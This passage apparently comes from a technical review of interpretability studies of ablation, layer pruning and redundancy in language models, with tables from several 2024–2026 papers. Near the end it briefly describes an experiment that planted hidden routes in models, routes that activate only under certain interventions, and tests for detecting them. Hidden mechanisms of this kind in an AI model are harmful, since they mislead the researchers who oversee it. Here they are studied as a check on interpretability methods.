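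Shrestha and colleagues also examined 100 wrong GSM8K answers from the intact Qwen and 100 from the pruned and retrained one. Logic errors made up 67 of the first set and 66 of the second, while purely arithmetic errors rose from 14 to 23. The researchers conclude that calculation accounts for a larger share of the failures after pruning. But the pruned model also failed on about 71% of problems, compared with 11% for the intact model. Per 100 problems attempted, logic errors therefore rose from about 7 to 47, and arithmetic errors from about 1.5 to 16. Pruning damaged both abilities, and most of the additional failures were logic errors.

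### Two missing layers and long reasoning

Recent models can improve their answers by first writing a long chain of reasoning. Wang and colleagues tested whether this still helps after one to three layers are removed from Qwen3-8B. They used three pruning methods. The first deleted the middle layers 20, 17 and 21, in that order, the second deleted the late layers 34, 33 and 32, and the third merged late layers into their neighbours, which keeps part of what the layers had learned. The table shows accuracy on 30 problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, averaged over the three methods, with no retraining after pruning.

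| Maximum length of reasoning, in tokens | One layer removed | Two layers removed |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 35.2% | 7.8% |
| 1,024 | 31.9% | 10.7% |
| 2,048 | 35.9% | 10.7% |
| 4,096 | 37.4% | 12.2% |
| 8,192 | 44.8% | 14.8% |

Qwen3-8B still benefited from longer reasoning with one layer removed, but with two removed, its accuracy started much lower and rose only 7 points with sixteen times as much reasoning. Even that gain is uncertain, because in two other sets of runs at what should be the same settings, accuracy was 16.7% and 20.0% at 1,024 tokens and slightly lower at 8,192. These repeated runs support Wang and colleagues' conclusion that removing two or three layers ends the benefit of longer reasoning.

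The pruned models often got stuck in repetition. With layers 20 and 17 deleted, Qwen3-8B repeated itself word for word in every answer examined, while the intact model did so in one in ten. Retraining on 1,000 or 10,000 worked solutions almost eliminated the repetition but did not restore the benefit of longer reasoning. In one example from the smaller model s1.1-7B, the pruned version kept returning to the correct intermediate result without finishing, while the retrained version reached a wrong answer without getting stuck.

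In s1.1-7B, removing a single layer substantially weakened the benefit. The researchers also deleted every layer of both models one at a time, and most deletions did noticeable harm. Long reasoning therefore provides little evidence of redundancy between layers, since the damage from removing a pair may simply be the sum of the losses from removing each layer alone.

### A transition point for multiple-choice answers

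In *Understanding Performance Collapse in Layer-Pruned Large Language Models via Decision Representation Transitions*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for the depth at which a model settles on an answer to a multiple-choice question. They applied the logit lens after each layer and calculated the average margin between the logit of the correct option and that of the strongest wrong one. This margin stayed negative through the early layers and then rose abruptly above zero, at layer 18 of 32 in Llama3-8B, layer 19 of 32 in Llama2-7B and layer 30 of 36 in Qwen3-4B. Before this point, the models' decoded answers tended to favour one option regardless of the question.

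The researchers call the layers before the transition the silent phase and those after it the decisive phase. They argue that models tolerate the loss of decisive layers but collapse when they lose silent ones. To test this, they deleted middle layers around the transition in Llama3-8B, singly and in pairs, without retraining.

| Layers deleted | ARC-Challenge (science questions) | HellaSwag | PIQA (everyday physics) |
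|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 72.3% | 47.4% | 80.6% |
| 18 | 81.7% | 65.0% | 80.9% |
| 19 | 82.7% | 71.9% | 79.9% |
| 17 and 18 | 55.0% | 37.6% | 77.1% |
| 18 and 19 | 65.7% | 51.0% | 79.5% |

On the science questions, deleting layer 18 or layer 19 alone left accuracy at 82–83%, but deleting both lowered it to 65.7%. The interaction is the sum of the two single-deletion scores, minus both the double-deletion score and the intact model's score, so it is positive if the intact model scored below about 99%. The table omits the intact score, but it was probably not much above 83%, because deleting layer 16 alone also left 82.8%. That would make the interaction about +16 points. Measured by accuracy, each layer matters much more once the other is gone.

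Layer 17 was more important by itself, as expected from the researchers' account. But none of the deletions made much difference on PIQA or two other tasks with only two options each, while accuracy fell clearly on all four tasks that usually offer four. The transition may therefore reflect how the model connects its knowledge to listed options rather than a general point at which it makes decisions. The logit lens is also unreliable in early layers, so a negative margin there does not show that the model has no answer yet.

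Shi and colleagues also deleted larger groups of layers by repeatedly removing the layer with the lowest Block Influence. Llama3-8B collapsed when they removed layer 17 after layers 18 to 28. This fits their account, but layer 17 was also the twelfth layer removed, and almost any model will fail after losing enough layers. Deleting the same number of layers in a different order would help to separate these explanations. Qwen3-4B is a counterexample to the stronger claim that removing silent layers triggers immediate collapse. The fourth layer they removed from it was layer 2, which is deep in the silent phase, and the model had not yet collapsed.

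The reported correlation between how late the transition comes and how many layers a model can lose is strong and negative (r = −0.96), but it comes from only three models, each tested on several tasks, so the effective sample size is closer to three than the number of data points suggests.

A collapsed model can still do much of the original's processing. After half of Llama3-8B's layers were removed, its final vectors, averaged over the positions in the text, most resembled those at layer 24 of the intact model, but at the position where the model gives its answer, they most resembled those at layer 9. The pruned model apparently got fairly far in processing the question but did not turn the result into a choice.

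### Removing content that many layers share

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), researchers at Anthropic left all the layers in place and instead removed a particular kind of content from the residual stream as it passed through them. The experiments used Claude models, mainly Sonnet 4.5.

To find this content, they developed the Jacobian lens. A small change to the residual stream at a middle layer affects the final vectors at that position and at every later one. The Jacobian is the matrix that describes these effects for very small changes. The researchers averaged it over 1,000 prompts:

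J = average of ∂(final vector at this or a later position) ÷ ∂(residual stream at the chosen layer)

Multiplying the unembedding matrix by J gives one direction for each vocabulary token. Moving the residual stream along the "spider" direction makes the model more likely, on average over many contexts, to output "spider" now or later. The logit lens is the special case in which J is the identity matrix, which assumes that the stream has the same format in every layer.

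On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, though the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the "spider" direction with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Such swaps redirected Sonnet 4.5's answer on 70% of 50 similar two-step questions.

They call the content that the lens picks out the J-space. At any position, it is a combination of about 25 of these directions and accounts for at most 10% of the variation in the residual stream. It carries meaningful content from about 38% to 92% of the model's depth, which covers the middle and late layers except the last few.

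To remove it, the researchers found the ten most active directions at each position and subtracted the part of the residual stream that lay along them. They did this throughout a band of layers and compared bands of three widths. They kept the directions for the intact model's ten most likely next tokens, so that the model could still output those tokens.

Removing the content at only one layer might not have been enough, because later layers can produce it again, as another experiment shows. The researchers took the model's representation of an unspoken intermediate step, such as China, and replaced only the part outside the J-space with the corresponding part for another country. This changed the answer on 28% of 90 questions. When they also held the relevant J-space content at its original values in every layer, the figure fell to 6%. Later layers had evidently been using the altered part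 to write the new country into the J-space.

The researchers tested the ablation on 14 tasks, using the smaller Haiku 4.5 as a reference point.

| Little affected by even the widest ablation | Fell well below the intact Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|
| General-knowledge questions with fixed options (MMLU) | Trivia questions without options (TriviaQA) |
| Finding an answer in a passage | Questions that need an unspoken intermediate step |
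| Judging sentiment | Completing analogies |
| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical | Summarising and translating |
| Picking the odd one out | Decoding a simple cipher and writing sonnets |

The model also remained fluent, and the ablation changed most of its next-token predictions on ordinary text much less than its answers to two-step questions. The widest ablation reduced accuracy on those questions to nearly zero. Deleting random directions served as a control, but a matched control for general damage needs more careful design.

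Analogy failed, but so did factual recall when the model had to produce the answer itself. The test therefore does not show whether the model failed at the analogies because it could not recall the facts or because it could not handle the relation. Separating these causes would require testing only analogies whose facts the ablated model could still state. Lee and colleagues applied the same restriction to intact models.

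With its J-space ablated, the model could choose the right fact from a list and find one in a passage, but it did badly on trivia questions without options. These results only partly support the claim in Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, that recalling simple facts does not involve the J-space.

Deleting two layers from Qwen3-8B did the most harm to long written reasoning, but after the J-space ablation, Sonnet 4.5 kept much more of its accuracy on GSM8K when it wrote out its steps than when it had to answer directly. Once a model has written down an intermediate result, it no longer has to keep that result in the residual stream. The comparison is only suggestive because the studies used different models and problems of different difficulty.

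### One fact in two forms

A model can keep using information after the copy in its J-space has changed. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and other languages and replaced the direction for each passage's language with the direction for another language. When they replaced Spanish with French, the model said that a Spanish passage was in French. It also named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and could detect a French sentence inserted into the text. The results were similar across eight passages.

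The language must therefore also be available in another form. The information is redundant, but the two forms are not interchangeable. The unaltered form was enough for the model to write Spanish, but the model did not use it to name the language correctly. An ablation can therefore destroy one ability completely while another ability that needs the same fact survives.

The researchers also removed a group of attention heads that copy J-space content from one position to another, about 1% of the heads in the relevant layers. The model's top prediction changed at only 5% of positions in ordinary text, compared with 2% when they removed the same number of random heads from the same layers. In another test, they inserted a concept such as "lightning" into the J-space while the model was processing a question, and asked it to report what it noticed. Removing the copying heads reduced the rate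 of correct reports from 54% to 9%, while removing random heads did not lower it. Judging the heads by next-token prediction alone would have understated their importance. The researchers removed the heads together, so the test does not show whether any single head was necessary.

The Jacobian lens has one direction per token, so it can miss shared content that no single token expresses, and it does not show how ideas relate to each other. An ability that survives the ablation might therefore depend on shared content that the lens cannot pick out. For instance, swapping number words often did not change the answer. The model may calculate with small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them in directions that do not match the tokens.

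### Redundant and synergistic layers

Some researchers look for redundancy without removing anything, by measuring how much information different parts of a model carry. Two parts are redundant in this sense if each provides the same information about something, and synergistic if together they provide information that neither provides alone. Suppose T is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so learning its value gives one bit of information.

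| Relation between A and B | Information about T from A alone | From B alone | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant: A and B are both copies of T | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Synergistic: T is 1 only when A and B differ | 0 bits | 0 bits | 1 bit |

In the synergistic case, A and B are independent and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Real components usually show a mixture of redundancy and synergy, along with information that only one of them carries. Urbina-Rodríguez and colleagues applied integrated information decomposition, which separates these kinds of information, to language models. According to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, they found a "synergistic core" in the middle layers, with more redundant layers before and after it.

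Models can spare their middle layers more easily than their early ones. Deleting one of the first few layers of Llama-3.1-8B lowered its score at looking up values by up to 80 points, more than deleting any later layer did. Lad and colleagues also found that models tolerated the deletion of middle layers better than that of the first or last ones. Even if two early components carry the same information about the text, later layers may depend on both, for example because they need the combined strength of the signal.

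These measures differ from an ablation because they only describe a model as it runs normally, and a component can carry information the model does not use. In the experiment with Spanish passages, the lens found "Spanish" about as often when the model continued the text as when it named the language, but changing that representation affected only the naming. A statistical measure based on those activations would count the information in both cases.

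Synergy in this sense also does not imply that two components form an AND. Llama3-8B still did well on the science questions when only layer 18 or only layer 19 was removed, but did much worse when both were. This is closer to an OR, even though both layers lie in the middle of the model, where the synergistic core would lead us to expect components that depend on each other.

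## Does a large joint effect show a shared function or general damage?

Removing a group of components can make a model fail even if the group does nothing specific to the task. Training fits later layers to a certain range of inputs, and the residual stream may leave that range when several contributions disappear at once. The group still counts as jointly necessary, because the behaviour fails without it. But the failure is then weak evidence about how the model does a particular task, such as recalling a capital, since many other abilities would probably fail too.

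General damage can look like redundancy. Suppose a neuron in the last feedforward layer takes input x and outputs ReLU(x − 10), and each unit of output lowers the margin of "Warsaw" by 1. Normally x is 5, so the neuron outputs 0, as it did throughout training. Three earlier components each contribute −3 to x.

| Components removed | x | Neuron's output | Loss of margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 0 | 0 |
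| Any one | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Any two | 11 | 1 | 1 |
| All three | 14 | 4 | 4 |

None of the three components supplies any information about Poland, yet their joint effect exceeds the sum of their single effects by 4, as if they were backups for each other.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways an ablation does harm, deletion and spoofing. Deletion removes information about the prompt that later components need, and it is the only one of the two that reflects what the ablated component was contributing. Spoofing gives later components false information. The replacement may resemble the output for a different prompt, or it may conflict with what the remaining components supply and produce activations that never occurred in training.

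Spoofing can also distort interactions. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* proves that the interaction effects in patching results scale with the distance between the original and replacement activations, and are negligible if the model responds almost linearly between the two. A drastic replacement may therefore make components look more interdependent than a mild one does.

### Logic units in a small language model

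In *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer*, Oskin (2026) trained a 12-layer transformer with 125 million parameters. A quarter of each feedforward layer's parameters belong to units that resemble logical operations, and the rest belong to ordinary units. Each logic unit calculates two numbers between 0 and 1, A and B, which can be read as the degree to which the current token has some property. It then outputs A × B ("A and B") and A × (1 − B) ("A and not B"). The model predicted text almost as well as a conventional one of the same size (perplexity 19.11 versus 19.00).

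Oskin zeroed the logic units' outputs, first in one layer at a time and then in all twelve, and measured the rise in prediction error in nats. Zeroing them in all twelve layers raised the error by 5.16 nats, which divides the probability of the right token by about 174 on average. The single-layer increases added up to only about 3.5 nats. The first layer accounted for 2.23 of these, and the other eleven averaged little more than 0.1 each. The units in those eleven layers therefore looked necessary as a group, even though zeroing them one layer at a time added little error on average.

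As a control, Oskin removed the same number of randomly chosen ordinary units from every layer.

| Units removed | After 50,000 training steps | After 100,000 steps | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic units, all layers | 3.20 | 3.74 | 5.16 |
| Ordinary units, all layers | 1.11 | 1.62 | 4.63 |
| Difference | 2.09 | 2.12 | 0.53 |
| Logic units, first layer only | 2.08 | 2.13 | 2.23 |

By the end of training, the control did 90% as much damage as removing the logic units. Oskin attributes most of the growth to co-adaptation, meaning that units come to depend on each other during training regardless of what they compute.

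The logic units remained somewhat more important than ordinary ones at every checkpoint, although the difference shrank to about a quarter of its earlier size. The large effect of the first layer also held steady, but that was the only layer where B carried much information. In deeper layers B stayed close to 0.5, so both outputs were roughly half of A and the unit worked much like an ordinary one. A logical function shared across the layers is therefore a poor explanation of the joint effect.

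Even the results that hold up need more controls. Oskin gives one control figure per checkpoint, with no range across random draws, so the final difference of 0.53 could partly reflect which ordinary units were drawn. The control also covers all the layers at once, so it cannot show whether the first layer's ordinary units matter as much as its logic units. This matters because models are often sensitive to any damage in their first layer.

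The comparison between 5.16 and 3.5 also needs its own control. Researchers could remove the ordinary units one layer at a time and compare the sum of the effects with 4.63. If that sum also fell well short, the gap between joint and separate effects would be a general result of removing so many units, not evidence that the logic units back each other up.

### Removing another task's circuit

Removing a group of components can hurt a task more than removing random components even if the group has no special connection to that task, because the group may matter for every task. Li and Subramani found that removing a task's own circuit lowered its accuracy by only 0.7 or 5.4 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit, depending on the circuit-finding method. Their six tasks were addition, Boolean logic, the "Mary and John" task, questions about the colours of objects, and two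 sets of science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they selected the top 10% of heads and feedforward layers by estimated importance, and the task's circuit consisted of the components selected in at least half of the examples.

With that method, the average gap of 5.4 points comes entirely from the two Gemma 2 models, where the gap was 13 to 14 points. In the two Llama models and Qwen3-4B, it was between −1.0 and 1.1 points.

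The circuits were unspecific largely because they shared feedforward layers. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to all six circuits, and 14 of these were feedforward layers, although such layers make up about 4% of the model's components. The other three were attention heads. One attended mainly to the start of the text, and two attended to the relevant tokens whatever the task. Two tasks may need different neurons among the thousands in a feedforward layer, but removing the whole layer damages both tasks.

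In the Gemma models, the first method made task-specific circuits almost impossible. An average example's circuit included 20 to 24 of the 26 feedforward layers, and any two sets of 20 out of 26 must share at least 14. Such a circuit also leaves too few feedforward layers to build a random control of the same size and type. But the finding does not depend on the Gemma models, because the gap was also small in the Llama and Qwen models, where the circuits of two tasks typically shared about half of their combined components.

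Circuits made of individual neurons were much more specific. Removing a task's own neurons lowered its score by 29.4 or 26.8 points more than removing another task's neurons did, again depending on the method. But these circuits were much less consistent across examples. In the median case, only about 4% of the neurons selected for an example belonged to the task's circuit, compared with 78–89% for heads and whole feedforward layers.

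In the "Mary and John" task, removing the neurons common to the examples left accuracy unchanged. Li and Subramani examined the task further in Gemma 2 2B using features, which are directions in the residual stream that a separate network has learned to pick out. Removing the 256 features common to the examples left accuracy at 100%, but removing the features that mattered most for each example lowered the log-probability of the right name by 12 to 20 nats. They conclude that the common features encode the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ between examples. So a model can need some group of features on every prompt, but not the same group each time.

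Testing on a second task can also overturn a result that passes strict random controls. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, looked for heads in GPT-2 small that help copy a word from a repeated sequence. Huang chose the five heads with the largest effects on half the examples and tested them on the other half. Removing one of these heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 nats on average, compared with 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for other heads in the same layers. None of 1,000 random draws of either kind had as large an effect as the chosen five.

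However, ablating the same heads also lowered log-probability on addition by about 0.27 nats. The difference between the two tasks, 0.139 nats, was not clearly larger than for random heads (p = 0.078), and in a larger rerun it fell to 0.056 (p = 0.274). These effects are measured in log-probability because accuracy could change little on either task. GPT-2 small answered 99.5% of the copying prompts correctly and none of the additions. Measuring accuracy instead can also change whether components are judged redundant.

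Huang removed heads one at a time and averaged the effects, for both the five chosen heads and the controls. This is a good test of whether the five heads matter individually, but a control for joint necessity requires removing all the heads in each random group at once.

Huang also found an error in existing code that no control group would have revealed. The code zeroed part of the attention layer's output after the model had mixed the heads together, so it did not remove any particular head. The resulting effects were almost uncorrelated with the correct ones (r = 0.057), and the two lists of top five heads did not overlap.

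Some groups pass these tests. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that zeroing five heads in Llama-3.1-8B lowered its score by 40.6% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but by only 1.0% on general tasks. Zeroing five random heads lowered the GSM8K score by 6.0%, with a standard deviation of 5.8.

### Choosing what replaces the group

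A result that depends on the arbitrary value zero should change when the experimenter uses averages instead. The results changed little in the two studies that tried this. Mean ablation of the five mathematics heads lowered the GSM8K score by 36.3%. Li and Subramani repeated their main experiments with averages taken over altered prompts, and the accuracy losses correlated closely with those from zero ablation (r = 0.97 for heads and feedforward layers, 0.80 to 0.86 for neurons). The average gaps between a task's own circuit and the others rose slightly, from 0.7 to 1.6 points and from 5.4 to 6.9.

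Getting similar results from two replacements doesn't prove that either is harmless, because an average can also be a value the head never produces. For example, if a head outputs 3 for one name and −3 for another, its average is 0.

Even outputs taken from real prompts can produce abnormal activations when combined. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves that combining parts of normal activations will eventually produce abnormal ones, unless the normal ones fill a box aligned with the parts being exchanged. In the paper's simplest case, normal activations lie within a circle of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from its centre. When experimenters replace the outputs of a whole group, taking them all from the same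 prompt keeps them consistent with each other, though not with the rest of the model.

Li and Janson designed optimal ablation to reduce such disruption. It replaces a component's output with whichever constant does the least harm:

a* = the value of a that minimises the average difference between the intact model's predictions and its predictions with the output fixed at a

The best constant is the same for every prompt, so it carries no information about any particular one. No other replacement that doesn't depend on the prompt can do less harm on average. This includes zero ablation and mean ablation, which also use constants, and resample ablation, which in effect picks a constant at random. Li and Janson therefore attribute any extra harm from these methods to spoofing.

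On the "Mary and John" task in GPT-2 small, that extra harm accounted for most of the total effect. For the median component, optimal ablation had 33% of the effect of mean ablation, 18% of that of resample ablation and 11% of that of zero ablation. This is compatible with the close agreement that Li and Subramani found, because two methods can rank groups in the same order even if both overstate the damage.

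Optimal ablation can understate necessity, however, because a well-chosen constant may replace part of the component's function, as the uppercasing vector did for GPT-2 medium's missing late feedforward layers. The method measures only the part of a component's contribution that varies between prompts. Ablating a group also requires fitting more constants, so the effect should be tested on prompts that weren't used to fit them.

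### Directions that hold the same information

Redundancy can also go undetected within a single layer. Researchers often test whether a model needs some piece of information by training a probe, a simple classifier that reads the information from a layer's activations. They then delete the direction the probe uses and check whether the model still performs the task. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that this deletion usually leaves the information in the layer.

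Suppose a layer stores a value y twice, as (y, y), and the probe reads the first coordinate. Deleting that coordinate leaves (0, y). The old probe fails, but a newly trained one can read y from the second coordinate. If the model itself uses the first coordinate, its performance collapses even though the information is still there. If it uses the second, its performance doesn't change. Neither probe's result shows whether the model needs y.

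Jiang tested transformers and other networks trained on simple tracking tasks, such as reporting whether the number of 1s so far in a string is odd or even. After Jiang deleted one direction, a new probe came within 0.02 of the original accuracy in 58 of 60 runs. Jiang then kept deleting directions and training new probes until no probe could beat guessing or until 100 of the layer's 128 directions were gone.

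On the odd-or-even task and another that tracks reorderings, the models lost at most 4.9% of their accuracy when a single direction was deleted. Deleting the whole set removed 78–98% of their accuracy above chance in nine of ten combinations of task and network, while deleting random sets of the same size removed at most 3.9%. The directions were therefore jointly necessary in almost every case, although they had looked irrelevant when deleted one at a time.

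Comparing chosen directions with random ones is harder when the group takes up most of the layer. On a third task, tracking how deeply brackets are nested, all the networks reached the limit of 100 directions, and deleting 100 random directions removed 31–64% of accuracy above chance. Jiang therefore compared smaller sets. In the transformer, deleting 32 chosen directions removed 83% of accuracy above chance, compared with 4% for 32 random ones.

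Oskin found a similar contrast in the language model with logic units. One unit in the first layer distinguished common function words, such as "the", from content words. Removing its output changed the prediction error by less than 0.001 nats. Deleting the direction for this distinction from the layer's whole output was 148 times as damaging as deleting a random direction of the same size, and the damage was greater at function words. Evidently, many units wrote along this direction.

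### A test for joint necessity

Suppose an experimenter suspects that three of the eleven feedforward layers in the last third of a 32-layer model are jointly necessary for recalling capitals. The experimenter chooses the three using half of the countries and tests them on the other half, where the intact model has an average margin of 6. The results below are invented.

| Step | Result | Rival explanation that it excludes |
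|---|---|---|
| Remove each of the three layers alone | Margin falls by 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 | One layer causes the whole effect |
| Remove all three together | Margin falls by 7.0, to −1.0 | The separate losses simply add up, which would give 1.2 |
| Remove every group of three from the other eight late layers | Margin falls by 1.5 on average and 2.8 at most | Losing any three late feedforward layers does this |
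| Remove the chosen three on a second task | Margin falls by 1.2 | The model needs these layers for everything |
| Replace their outputs with ones from other prompts instead of zeros | Margin falls by 6.1 | Later layers fail because zeros are unfamiliar |
| Insert their outputs from one prompt into a run on another | Margin moves 70% of the way to the first prompt's answer | The layers keep the model stable but carry nothing about the answer |

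The effect of removing a group cannot be calculated from the effects of removing its members one at a time. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) makes this point about pairs of heads. Patching one head does not, in general, show whether its effect would stay the same if the other head were changed, so the experimenter must run the missing interventions. For a group of three layers, also removing each of the three pairs would show whether the group is minimal.

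The eight other layers form only 56 groups of three, so all of them could be tested. Removing each of the eight layers alone as well would show how much the joint effect of removing an ordinary group exceeds the separate effects of removing its layers. Oskin's experiment lacks this comparison. A stricter control would match the groups on both size and the damage they do, as Gong and colleagues did when they searched for wrong sets of heads to compare with the name-movers.

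The second task determines how specific the conclusion can be. If the task is copying a city's name from the prompt, a small loss on it suggests that the layers matter more for recall than for copying. If the task is recalling currencies, a small loss suggests that they matter more for capitals than for other facts. Either way, the intact model should have a similar margin on both tasks and give its answers in the same form. The experimenter should also remove the 56 control groups on the second task, because that task may simply be harder to disrupt.

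Using two replacements guards against a result specific to zero ablation. If only zero ablation does much damage, the layers may supply a constant that later components rely on, or the zeros may have pushed those components outside their normal range. Mean or optimal ablation, which can preserve such a constant, would help distinguish these explanations.

As in any patching experiment, the result of the restoration test depends on the pair of prompts. If the layers supply the identity of the city, inserting their outputs from "The capital of Poland is" into a run on "The capital of China is" should favour "Warsaw". If they supply the relation "capital of", as the vector from GPT-2 medium seemed to, the answer would remain "Beijing". To test for the relation, the experimenter should insert the same outputs into a run on "The currency of Poland is". A failed restoration does not disprove joint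 necessity, since a necessary group need not be sufficient. But restoration can reveal effects that small removals miss. In one of Jiang's networks, inserting a layer's activations at a single position restored 97.5% of the difference between two answers, although deleting one direction there had almost no effect.

A successful restoration can also mislead, if the inserted outputs produce the expected answer by a route the model never normally uses. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted such routes in four models, from GPT-2 small to Qwen2.5-7B. The routes stayed inactive on all the test prompts, but some interventions activated them. In a task on choosing "he" or "she", two common measures of distance from normal activations did worse than chance at identifying those interventions (ROC-AUC of 0.21 to 0.46), so greater distance was not a reliable sign that a planted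 route was active.

A much better test limited later neurons to the range seen in normal runs with the same answer, then checked whether the intervention still worked. It identified the misleading successes with a ROC-AUC of 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted route pushed individual neurons outside their range. When only the combination of values was abnormal, the ROC-AUC fell to 0.39 to 0.70 in the three larger models. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the share was about 30% for one method that searches for directions that change the answer.

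Experimenters could apply the same check to group removals. The neuron in the first example always outputs 0 in normal runs, so limiting it to its normal range would keep it at 0 even with all three components removed. The loss of 4 would then disappear, showing that it was damage from an unfamiliar input.

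## Does a task have one circuit or many?

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) argue against the usual assumption that a model has only one circuit for each behaviour. They call this assumption the Functional Anisotropy Hypothesis. In GPT-2 small, they found pairs of subgraphs that do the "Mary and John" task perfectly and share few connections.

### Searching for a second subgraph

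These subgraphs are made up of connections between components. Each connection carries one component's output to one later component, so an experimenter can cut a feedforward layer's connection to one head and leave its other connections intact. A head has separate inputs that determine where it attends and what information it moves. GPT-2 small has about 32,500 connections when these inputs are counted separately.

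*Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity* (2024) presents DiscoGP, a method that searches for sheaves. A sheaf is a subgraph that contributes to a task in the full model and can also perform it alone, with every other connection set to zero. This test is stricter than many used for circuits, which instead fill the excluded connections with outputs from a different prompt. Those outputs can still supply much of what a normal run contains.

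DiscoGP gives each connection an adjustable probability of being kept and trains these probabilities while the model's own weights stay fixed. To find a second sheaf, Chen and colleagues add a penalty for overlap with the sheaves they already have. The search then minimises

loss = error on the task + a × size + b × success of the rest of the model + c × overlap

where a, b and c are fixed weights. The size term is the average probability of keeping a connection, and the overlap term adds up the same probabilities for connections in earlier sheaves only. The term for the rest of the model matters later. As *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (2026) explains, it rewards the search for finding a subgraph without which the model performs poorly.

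| | Sheaf A | Sheaf B |
|---|---|---|
| Connections | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| Accuracy of the sheaf alone | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the model without the sheaf | 46.2% | 45.8% |

An answer counts as correct if the right name has a higher probability than the repeated one, so guessing would score 50%. The sheaves share 96 connections, or 4.1% of the 2,351 that belong to at least one of them. That is about twice the 46 or so that two random sets of the same sizes would share, though Chen and colleagues describe the overlap as close to chance.

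Without the penalty, two searches from different random starting points overlapped by 18.5%. The search therefore tends to select certain connections, even though it can do without most of them. The sheaves also differ more in their connections than in their components. Each uses about 70% of the model's components, and 64.2% of the components in at least one sheaf are in both.

The result was similar on other tasks, which involved English grammar and completing Python documentation. The paired sheaves were 91–100% accurate and overlapped by 5–11%.

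### Twenty sheaves and a chain of three connections

Chen and colleagues then ran the penalised search 20 times on the "Mary and John" task. The sheaves had an average of 929 connections and an accuracy of 99.6%. Only 11 connections appeared in all 20, while 7,382 appeared in at least one. In Pythia-160M, where the sheaves were about 80% accurate, 39 connections appeared in all of them and 11,470 in at least one.

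The researchers take the shrinking intersection as evidence that the sheaves have no common core. But this is a strict test, because a connection must appear in all 20 sheaves to count. If each search had a 90% chance of including some useful connection, all 20 would include it only 12% of the time. The sheaves are also much more alike than random sets, which would together cover about 14,300 connections and almost certainly have no connection common to all 20.

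The 11 shared connections were over 90% accurate by themselves, and a chain of three of them was 86.7% accurate. The chain runs from the input to the first feedforward layer, then to head 7 in layer 10, and then to the output.

The chain probably works by counting names. Head 7 in layer 10 is the copy-suppressing head that McDougall and colleagues studied, which lowers the logits of tokens it attends to. In the sheaf, the inputs that determine where it attends are zero, so it should spread its attention evenly over the prompt. "John" occurs twice and "Mary" once, so the head should lower "John" more, which favors the correct answer, "Mary". In the intact model, the same head attends to the name the model is about to predict and lowers "Mary" instead.

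Chen and colleagues also removed these three connections from the full model.

| Connections removed | Accuracy of the rest of the model |
|---|---|
| Any one | 99.8–99.9% |
| Any two | 31.3–31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

The model can still do the task when any one connection is cut, but it fails when any two are cut. The chain alone does not explain this, because cutting one connection already blocks it. The second cut must do its damage by some other route. With two connections cut, the model does worse than guessing, which means it tends to favour the repeated name.

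When the researchers barred the search from using any of the three connections, it found no sheaf with more than 80% accuracy on the whole task. After they split the prompts by the order of the names, it found accurate sheaves without those connections. They conclude that the connections seem indispensable only because researchers treat the two kinds of prompt as one task.

However, the split makes the task much easier. The answer is always the first name if every prompt mentions Mary, then John, then John again, and always the second if every prompt mentions John, then Mary, then John again. A sheaf could score perfectly on either set by using the position of a name, without detecting which name occurs twice. The experiment therefore does not show that GPT-2 small can do the full task without these connections.

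### Why does removing one sheaf disable the other?

Removing sheaf A lowers the model's accuracy to 46.2%, even though 1,193 of sheaf B's 1,289 connections remain. This suggests that B is not an independent way to do the task.

The 96 shared connections could be the reason. They would have to be if adding connections never hurt performance, because B's other 1,193 connections could not then do the task alone. Under this monotonicity assumption, every necessary set shares at least one connection with every sufficient set, so two sheaves with no connections in common could not both pass Chen and colleagues' tests.

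Experiments with the three-connection chain support this explanation. Deleting the chain from the 20 sheaves lowered their average accuracy to 52.3%, and deleting it alone from the full model made the model fail. Sheaves A and B probably both contain the chain, since the search did so badly without it. The direct test would be to run B's 1,193 unshared connections alone.

Interference is also possible, because adding connections can reduce accuracy. Sheaf B succeeded with everything else set to zero. In the model without A, about 30,000 other connections are active alongside what remains of B, and they may push the output towards "John" or give B's components unfamiliar inputs. Accuracy without the chain is 31%, which shows that the rest of the model can push the output towards the wrong name. Chen and colleagues do not test whether interference stops B from working. If B's unshared connections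 work alone, an experimenter could test this by starting with them and gradually restoring the others.

Another possibility is that the search builds a working subgraph instead of finding one that the model uses. Choosing which of 32,500 connections to keep is a form of training, even if the weights never change. The search is also rewarded for making the rest of the model fail, so the 46.2% is partly a result of that training. The search could lower that figure by including connections whose removal disrupts the model, regardless of what they do in the sheaf.

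Results from another search method, Edge Pruning, give this concern some support. When circuits for the "Mary and John" task only had to choose the right name, the least similar ones overlapped by 6.4%. When they had to match GPT-2's probabilities for the whole vocabulary, the minimum overlap rose to 34%. Some of the variety therefore comes from requiring each subgraph only to choose the right name.

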